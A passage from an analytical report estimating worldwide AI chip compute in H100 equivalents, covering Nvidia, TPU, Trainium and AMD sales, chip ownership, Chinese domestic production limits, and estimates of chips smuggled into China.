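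The Blackwell gap is harder to explain by rounding. A count of 2.54 million chips is about 5 million pieces of silicon, and an executive reporting sales to investors would be more likely to round down than up. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that it gave too much weight to the more expensive versions. B100s and standalone B200s cost less than the chips in Nvidia's large rack systems, whose prices the model uses.

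Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would narrow both gaps but wouldn't close them both. Moving about $9 billion would lower the Hopper count to 4 million and, at the model's average Blackwell price of about $39,000, add some 220,000 Blackwell chips, about half of what is missing. Making up the rest would require Blackwell prices about 8% lower than the model assumes.

The two errors don't cancel in terms of compute, because a Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half Hopper chips. If Huang's totals are right, the model understates Nvidia's sales outside China by about 7% in H100e. That error is small compared with the intervals on most of Epoch AI's figures, where the upper bound is typically about twice the lower bound.

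The Hopper half of the check is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI partly fitted its model to Nvidia's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), its staff found in January 2026 that a programming error had made the model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. Using a direct disclosure this way is sensible, but it means the close match for Hopper can't independently confirm the prices.

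Huang's totals also exclude China, so they can't be used to check the counts of chips made for China. Other evidence supports the H20 count. Analysts cited by Reuters put 2024 shipments at about 1 million, close to the 963,000 in Epoch AI's database. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, which would be about 400,000 chips at about $11,400 each. The counts of A800s and H800s are less certain, because Nvidia never reported revenue for either chip and Epoch AI inferred the counts from China's share of Nvidia's sales, according to the *Methodology* for its estimates of chip owners.

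### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so an estimate can't start from its chip revenue. It buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue for its fiscal year 2024, and its executives have said that 65% to 70% of this, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion, comes from custom accelerators. Broadcom's other large customer for such chips was Meta, which reported spending $987 million with Broadcom that year, so Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

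Epoch AI has to estimate the price of a TPU by adding up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and remaining hardware, then allowing for Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. The estimate for the TPUv7 is about $12,000. The Information reported the same price, while one research firm put it at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

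Google also says little about which TPU versions it orders, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports and conversations with experts. In January 2026, expert feedback persuaded Epoch AI that it had underestimated how fast Google switches to new versions. It revised the mix of versions and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimated compute by 36%, because the new mix had more of the recent, faster versions.

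Broadcom's revenue has become a less reliable guide to Google's purchases since then. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta among Broadcom's growing shipments in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that deliveries of OpenAI's first chip began in that quarter. Outsiders must estimate each new customer's share of the revenue before they can tell what Google bought.

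The central figure for Amazon comes from its February 2026 results, in which the company said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", without specifying whether this meant delivered or in operation. Epoch AI treats it as the number delivered by the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10%. Before the announcement, Epoch had estimated 2.5 million from the size of Amazon's data centres and guesses about what share of the chips they held. A Trainium2 can fairly be rated at two thirds of an H100, so the correction removed more than 700,000 H100e from the world total. By ChinaTalk's figures, that is more than all the compute China bought legally from Nvidia and AMD before the H200.

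AMD combines AI chips with ordinary server processors in its data centre revenue. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from its MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI interpolates between these figures, then estimates the AI share of data centre revenue for each quarter of 2025, for example 25% to 40% in the second. To estimate how many chips AMD sold, it divides the resulting AI revenue by prices that run from about $10,000 for an MI300X bought in bulk to $25,000 or more for the newest models. The estimates are uncertain by a large percentage, but AMD sells so much less than Nvidia that this hardly changes the global total.

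The same revenue method works for Cambricon, a listed Chinese designer, and not for Huawei, which publishes no comparable figures.

### The global total and its growth

Global estimates have grown quickly, partly because chip sales have risen and partly because researchers now include more chips. In an early estimate, Epoch AI assumed that every Nvidia chip sold from 2023 onwards was an H100 and estimated that roughly 3 million H100e were sold between early 2022 and mid-2024. The database that replaced this estimate appeared on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at over 15 million H100e and says the chips alone would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption.

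A later edition of the Epoch AI estimate puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Most of the difference from the first edition probably comes from the last months of 2025, since the Nvidia accounts available for that edition ended in October. Fourth-quarter figures from Voronoi, a data graphics site, add up to about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google's TPUs.

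Dean's forecast of April 2025 implied a world stock of 19.5 million at the end of that year, very close to Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so it must have started the year at under 7 million, whereas Dean put it at 8.5 million.

On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6 times a year. An earlier finding, from January 2026, was that the world's capacity doubled every seven months, but that rate is for the total stock of compute rather than quarterly sales. There are signs of a further slowdown in sales growth, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell,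 in the quarter that ended in July.

If quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100e in late 2025, the industry will add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, and individual quarters can be far from the trend. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice the figures for both late 2025 and the previous quarter, as Google's orders moved to more powerful chips.

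China's estimated share therefore depends heavily on the date of the total. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of the stock at the end of 2025 but only about 5% of 53 million. The share also depends on the unit. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times. China's share of agent capacity could be falling faster than its share of H100e.

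### Who owns the chips and who uses them

To find a country's share, researchers must assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this for the largest buyers. According to its figures, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, the five "hyperscalers" with the biggest networks of data centres, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign. For Nvidia's, Epoch AI begins with the company's statements that large cloud providers account for about half of its data centre revenue. It splits this half using analysts' estimates and then compares the results with each company's investment spending. In 2025 Microsoft bought about 21% of the total, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Large buyers also get a discount, so their share of the chips is higher than their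 share of revenue. If hyperscalers buy half of Nvidia's output at a discount of d, their chips per dollar exceed the average by a factor of

(1 − 0.5 × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With discounts of 5% to 10%, this raises their chip counts by about 3% to 6%.

When a company publishes its electricity capacity, Epoch AI can use that instead of Nvidia's revenue shares to estimate the company's compute. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had 850 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025. Its earlier accounts gave both chip counts and megawatts, from which Epoch AI derives about 1,470 watts per Hopper chip, including the rest of the server and other equipment. Newer chips use more power. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute belongs to owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI,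 and nobody outside Nvidia has a full list of these owners.

China's entry in this database is the sum of declared sales. Nvidia has legally sold about 400,000 H100e to Chinese customers since 2022. The database lists smuggled chips separately, and it added them on 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owner estimates. Rented chips count towards the company that owns them.

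A newer database, published in September 2026, covers compute use and relies mostly on evidence about power and spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and the model converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's suppliers bought Nvidia chips in the same proportions as everyone else. A second calculation divides OpenAI's cloud spending by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. The estimate for Anthropic is over 1 million at the end of 2025, but it depends on a memo about Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors.

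Together, the two companies used about a seventh of the world's chips but owned almost none of them. The database of users covers only five American developers. Extending it to ByteDance or Alibaba would require figures for their power or cloud spending abroad.

### What a ban does to the evidence

While Nvidia could sell the H20 to China, a researcher could assign almost every unit to a Chinese customer without tracing it. After a ban, H20 sales disappear from the accounts, and revenue from any banned chip that reaches China appears under another product and region.

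Suppose a server maker in Taiwan buys a thousand H100s, builds them into servers and sells them to a company in Malaysia, which passes them on to a buyer in Shenzhen. Nvidia records the revenue when it delivers the chips to the server maker. The billing address is the server maker's, or that of whichever office pays its invoices. Nvidia's accounts are correct, and Epoch AI's model counts the thousand chips accurately. But a researcher who assigns chips by customer will place them somewhere in Asia outside China, with the many other chips whose owners nobody can identify.

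The unassigned quarter of Nvidia's sales is big enough to include a lot of smuggled chips. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so this quarter comes to more than 3 million. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, and it assumes that none of them came from the largest customers. At the top of that range, about half of the unassigned compute would be in China. At the bottom, legal sales would still be the larger source of China's compute.

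Nvidia's total revenue can't show how many chips were smuggled. A smuggled chip raises revenue by the same amount as one that stays in Malaysia, and smuggling often adds no sales because a legitimate buyer would have taken the chip instead. Even if every smuggled chip were an additional sale, the effect would be too small to detect. At $28,200 each, 100,000 smuggled H100s are worth $2.8 billion, less than 3% of Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025, while the range of possible prices alone changes the estimated number of Hopper chips by about 13% in either direction.

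The estimate of the world total therefore remains much more reliable under export controls than the estimate of China's share. The total already includes smuggled chips, so adding them would count them twice. All of the error is in the division between countries, and it always understates China's share because banned chips in China are counted as another country's. If declared sales to China fall to zero after a ban, researchers can't conclude that China has stopped getting chips.

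Counts based on sales also leave out of China's total the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and did so even when renting it was entirely legal. Epoch AI names ByteDance as one of Oracle's cloud customers, and any such count lists the chips ByteDance rents from Oracle as American-owned. A Chinese company that responds to a ban by renting abroad instead of buying at home will therefore seem to have lost compute that it has replaced.

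H200s sold legally to China are hard to count, as A100s were in 2022, because Nvidia sells the chip worldwide and Epoch AI's model does not distinguish an H200 sold to Alibaba from one sold in Texas. The estimate for China therefore depends on Nvidia choosing to report its sales there separately, as it did for licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026.

The accounts also lag behind changes in the rules. Nvidia reports about three weeks or more after a quarter ends, so a change in the first days of a quarter can take nearly four months to show in its figures, unless the company has to warn investors sooner, as it did about the H20 in April 2025. BIS announced its rule on rented compute three weeks after Nvidia's October quarter closed, so the first accounts that could reflect it are those for the quarter ending in January 2027, which Nvidia will probably publish in February.

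## Estimates of chip production inside China

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute that Chinese designers have produced. Unlike Nvidia, it doesn't publish sales figures that researchers can use to count its chips, so analysts estimate how many its suppliers could have made. Output can't exceed what the scarcest input allows, whether that is processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging.

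### From wafers and memory to chips

A chip factory cuts each finished wafer into many separate pieces, called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. Huawei's main factory partner is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The estimate is a comparison of two sums:

chips the silicon allows = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

chips the memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

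China's output of AI chips is limited by its supply of processor dies or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whichever runs out first, and some chips then fail in packaging. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. About 80 such dies fit on a standard wafer, so if SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month and 40% of the dies worked, there would be enough dies for 3.8 million 910Cs a year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs.

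In this example, even a large error in the yield would leave the total unchanged, which is useful because nobody outside SMIC knows its yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50% at SMIC, against 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. Yield also falls steeply as dies get bigger, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a report comparing Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI calculates that a factory with a 70% yield on 137 mm² phone chips would get only 12% on 800 mm² dies. At the same defect rate, the yield on 910C dies would be about 18%, and the 20,000 wafers would still be enough for 1.7 million chips.

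Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would yield about 35% at that defect rate. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how Chinese designers could reach large volumes by joining smaller dies with advanced packaging. The change reduced performance, with a 950 counting as about 0.5 H100e, compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C.

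According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that Huawei gets a finished Ascend chip about eight months after SMIC starts the wafer, compared with three months for chips made at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts in June would become finished chips the following February.

### Huawei's output in 2025

For its chip sales database, Epoch AI compared counts of Huawei's chips from other analysts, including SemiAnalysis and the investment research firm Bernstein, instead of building its own model. The table's H100e column shows each count multiplied by Epoch AI's approximate conversion rate, which is 0.34 for the older 910B and 0.77 for the 910C.

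| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 555,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | about 530,000 |

Bloomberg reported about 300,000 910Cs. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascends of all kinds, though it may have excluded chips made partly outside China. Epoch AI followed SemiAnalysis most closely because SemiAnalysis had published far more detail. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes the total implied by Bernstein's count, so anyone who trusts SemiAnalysis and Bernstein equally would need a wider interval.

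Estimates also differ on how fast the chips are. Published figures for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and those for the 910C from about 750 to 800 trillion. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes twice the 16-bit speed. These differences matter less than the gap between peak and actual speed. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. At that rate, 600,000 910Cs would count as 360,000 H100e, and Huawei's 2025 total would fall to about 430,000 H100e, below Epoch AI's interval. These tests come from one user, however, and Huawei's software may have improved since.

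### Cambricon and the smaller makers

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, and its annual report gives numbers of chips as well as revenue. It sold 117,436 units in 2025, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI removes these as follows:

1. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon sold 38,943 units in 2024 and made 25,042.
2. Independent estimates put 2024 shipments of its AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000. Epoch AI therefore treats the 25,042 as Siyuan 590s and the other 13,901 units sold as small chips.
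3. Small chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. At the same price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan represents about 7,204 chips.
4. Subtracting these from total sales leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s. At 0.26 H100e each, they come to about 28,700 H100e.

The second step is a guess, but it hardly affects the result. If Cambricon had sold no small chips in 2025, the total would be 1,900 H100e higher. The conversion rate matters more. Epoch AI's rate of 0.26 comes from a press report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion would give a rate of 0.35 and a total of over 38,000 H100e.

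ChinaTalk adds the other designers, using Epoch AI's figures for Huawei:

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 910C | 650,000 | 498,971 |
| Huawei, 910B | 600,000 | 201,798 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 |
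| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 |
| Total | about 2.4 million | about 904,000 |

The nine companies other than Huawei made nearly half of the chips but supplied less than a quarter of the compute. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, and most of the uncertainty comes from the rates used to convert chips to H100e, especially Huawei's. ChinaTalk counts more Cambricon chips than Epoch AI, which estimates about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, but the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

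The total is also out of date, because the Huawei counts end in 2025 and some of the smaller makers' counts end in June of that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will add 880,000 H100e in 2026, almost as much as all Chinese designers had made before then.

### Memory or factories

Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, of which Huawei would need at most 20,000. They concluded that memory was the limit, because Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. They also pointed out that China had asked the United States in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for advanced chipmaking machines or more access to TSMC. Epoch AI also identified memory as the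 limit in its report on Huawei.

Other analysts emphasise manufacturing limits. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, pointed to restricted chipmaking tools and low yields. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the 950 is weaker than the 910C because SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in volume. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for SMIC's lines could sharply limit the increase.

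Both can be right, because SMIC may have ample total capacity while a smaller customer still can't get enough. Huawei needs the same lines for its phone chips, which are smaller and give SMIC better yields. The scarcest input also depends on the design. The 950PR, one version of Huawei's 950, uses slower memory that is probably close to the LPDDR used in phones. CXMT makes plenty of LPDDR, so the HBM shortage does not limit that chip, but wafers or packaging might. Epoch AI accepts that its projections based on Chinese memory would be upper bounds if wafers or packaging ran short before memory did.

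A Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gives some reason to take the factory limit seriously. According to the report, Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including dies it already had in stock. The 910C and the 950 each use two dies, so that is enough for up to 800,000 chips, and reading the 1.6 million as a count of chips would overstate the plan by a factor of two. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies, though Huawei may have raised its plans since the report.

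### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Much of the output counted as domestic production contains foreign parts. Before the US restrictions on HBM announced in December 2024 took full effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline for full compliance, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US controls. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers cost about $500 million. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

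These stockpiles delay the effect of a ban. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that production in late 2024 and in 2025 used about 7.6 million, including memory lost in failed packages, which left 2.8 million at the start of 2026. Each finished 910C uses up ten stacks on average, because it needs eight and one package in five fails, so the remainder was enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026, up to two years after the ban.

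Controls on tools take longer to affect production, because machines already imported keep working for years after their sellers lose the right to export more. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment in the gap between American controls and the matching Dutch and Japanese ones, which can come six months later or not at all. CXMT stockpiled tools this way in 2024. Even a chip made wholly from Chinese silicon and memory therefore depends partly on past imports.

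### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on Huawei's sources of memory. The H100e figures below use Epoch AI's conversion method and add up to its published total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
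| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

By this estimate, chips with foreign HBM make up a third of Huawei's output but 43% of its compute. The smuggling figures are the weakest, and Epoch AI calls them speculative. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. Patel and colleagues believed this smuggling route had closed by September 2025.

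The figure for Chinese HBM is also doubtful. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's most advanced version was reportedly in an early production run, and Huawei would not say who makes the HBM it designs. If the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM were not produced this year, the total would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

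Huawei's reported revenue forecast also suggests that the estimate of 1.5 million chips may be high. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware. That is $8,000 per chip, half the roughly $16,000 price that Blablová and Rahman give for a 910B. This check is rough because Huawei may earn nothing on chips it installs in its own data centres, and it may have raised its forecast since.

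Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of that, and the share is at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the compute of an Nvidia chip.

For later years, Epoch AI's main projection excludes the stockpile and smuggling and counts only chips that use Chinese HBM. On that basis, Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei produces just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in HBM shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the gap is still about 100 times. Measured by memory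 bandwidth, Huawei's output is a larger share of Nvidia's, at 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

Epoch AI's projection of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM is sensitive to timing. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes another five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

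McGuire reached similar shares by assuming chip numbers, without modelling memory. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, and its compute falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027. In his aggressive case, it makes twice as many, and its share falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He described the aggressive case's 800,000 chips for 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure as 200,000 to 300,000, which appears to be its forecast for 2026 with only Chinese memory. His aggressive case therefore matches current estimates for 2025 better than his median case does. His conclusion still holds, because Huawei's share falls in both cases.

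### Nearly 90% of the Chinese market

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast in August that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* names Huawei and Cambricon as the expected winners. The 90% forecast is compatible with Huawei's 4% because TrendForce compares Chinese chips with all high-end AI chips sold in China, where Nvidia now sells very little, while Epoch AI compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide.

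If Chinese designers sell 1 million H100e at home in 2026 and foreign companies sell 110,000, the domestic share is 90%. Those 1 million H100e are equal to only about 4% of what Nvidia ships worldwide. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, the domestic share would drop below 60% without any change in Chinese production. TrendForce may measure the market in chips or revenue instead, but an import decision would have a similar effect.

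So the high share mostly shows that Nvidia's chips are absent. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said this autumn that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China but that Huawei lacked the capacity to supply even its home market, according to ServerNews' Russian news report *Глава Huawei*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters while admitting that supply was short. The earlier launch doesn't increase Huawei's supply of memory.

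A market share measures how far China's purchases have moved to domestic suppliers, and says little about how much compute the country has.

### Whether import bans raised output

Chinese designers sold far more chips after the United States banned the H20 in April 2025, but the ban can't explain much of that year's increase. If Cambricon's chips took as long to make as Huawei's, wafers that SMIC started after the ban would have become finished chips in December at the earliest. Cambricon sold more than four times as many Siyuan 590s in 2025 as in 2024, so on that timeline it must have ordered most of them before the ban. Huawei's output that year depended on a stock of HBM that higher demand could not increase.

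Prices and customers could change much faster than production. Cambricon's average price per Siyuan 590 rose 26%, from 46,560 to 58,760 yuan, and by more in dollars because the yuan strengthened. Epoch AI links the increase partly to the ban and partly to ByteDance, which probably bought about 80% of Cambricon's chips in 2024 at a discount. In 2025, four new buyers joined Cambricon's top five. Government priority for domestic chips also helps determine which designers get SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory, but it doesn't immediately increase the supply of either.

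Over several years, the bans may have increased production. According to American Affairs (2026), making chip tools at home is now Beijing's top industrial priority, and CXMT is building new factories. But China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, so some of this investment would have happened anyway. Patel and colleagues' comparison of 5 million possible 910Cs with at most 300,000 also suggests that the American controls on memory and tools reduced China's output in 2026 by much more than any extra effort increased it.

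The 950PR is the chip most likely to have been produced because of the restrictions. Huawei seems to have designed it around memory that CXMT could already make, and Chinese companies with easy access to Nvidia's chips would have had less reason to buy it. It accounts for half of Huawei's estimated chip production this year. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it mainly for processing prompts, where slow memory matters least.

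## Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers estimate how many chips are smuggled into China using evidence from either end of the smuggling route. Outside China, prosecutors and journalists sometimes discover that chips have gone missing from lawful trade. Inside China, sellers advertise chips that US rules bar from the country, and reporters can count the sellers and ask how much they sell. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both ends, so the two estimates should roughly match.

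Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses both ends. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts this at roughly a third of China's compute, excluding chips rented abroad. If this figure replaced the smuggling estimate in ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, smuggled chips would make up a little over a fifth of the total.

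The estimate covers only 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then.

### Chips missing from lawful trade

Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and investigative reporting, and left out attempts known to have failed. The entries below don't add up exactly to its totals because of rounding.

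| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Eight smaller cases | about 17,000 | about 17,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute, and no court has ruled on either. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged several people connected with the server builder Supermicro. They allege that $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers went to a company that was passing them on to China. One defendant, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained 141,000 H100e. It converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips and assumes that half were B200s, at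 2.53 H100e each.

Prosecutors give a specific value only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025. Those were worth $510 million, or about 29,000 H100e at the same conversion rate. But prosecutors also allege that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value that arrived.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. It had imported at least 136,000 of them by November 2025, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The table's figure of 50,000 is the difference. Some or all of those chips could have been in storage or in transit, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from zero to 50,000. The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed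 over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

The Hao Global case shows why such discounts are necessary. The Texas company and its founder pleaded guilty to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At $28,200 a chip, the average price used earlier for Nvidia's Hopper generation, that would be about 5,700 chips. The plea agreement indicates that 1,776 reached China, less than a third. A case's reported value can include chips that never reached China, and in most other cases nobody has established how many did.

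After adjusting individual cases, Epoch AI applies a general discount for false or overstated allegations. It assumes that 80% of what the sources allege is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.

### The share of smuggling that comes to light

The discounted cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Epoch AI scales them up with an assumed detection rate:

smuggled compute = reported compute that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that gets reported

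Epoch AI's main text gives this rate a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%. The note probably matches the model. Epoch AI uses a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, for some of its other inputs. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two bounds, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but about 28% for 10% and 80%.

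The median estimate from the diversion side is 530,000 H100e, and 24.5% of that is about 130,000, roughly what must remain of the 282,000 after the discounts. The table divides both figures by different detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if all 282,000 H100e arrived | Total if 130,000 H100e arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 217,000 |
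| 80% | 353,000 | 163,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% cuts the estimated total by a factor of eight, whichever starting figure is right. The high end of the published interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million, is about nine times the low end, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Whether the upper detection rate is 60% or 80% affects only the low end of the interval.

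The evidence for a detection rate near 25% comes from other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than many other smugglers, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments too. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish a specific rate. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion they usually miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of exported servers. If investigators find half of the large schemes rather than a quarter, the diversion estimate would be half as large.

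### Chips on sale in China

The estimate from the Chinese side doesn't need a detection rate for crimes. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so sellers can advertise. The method is

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

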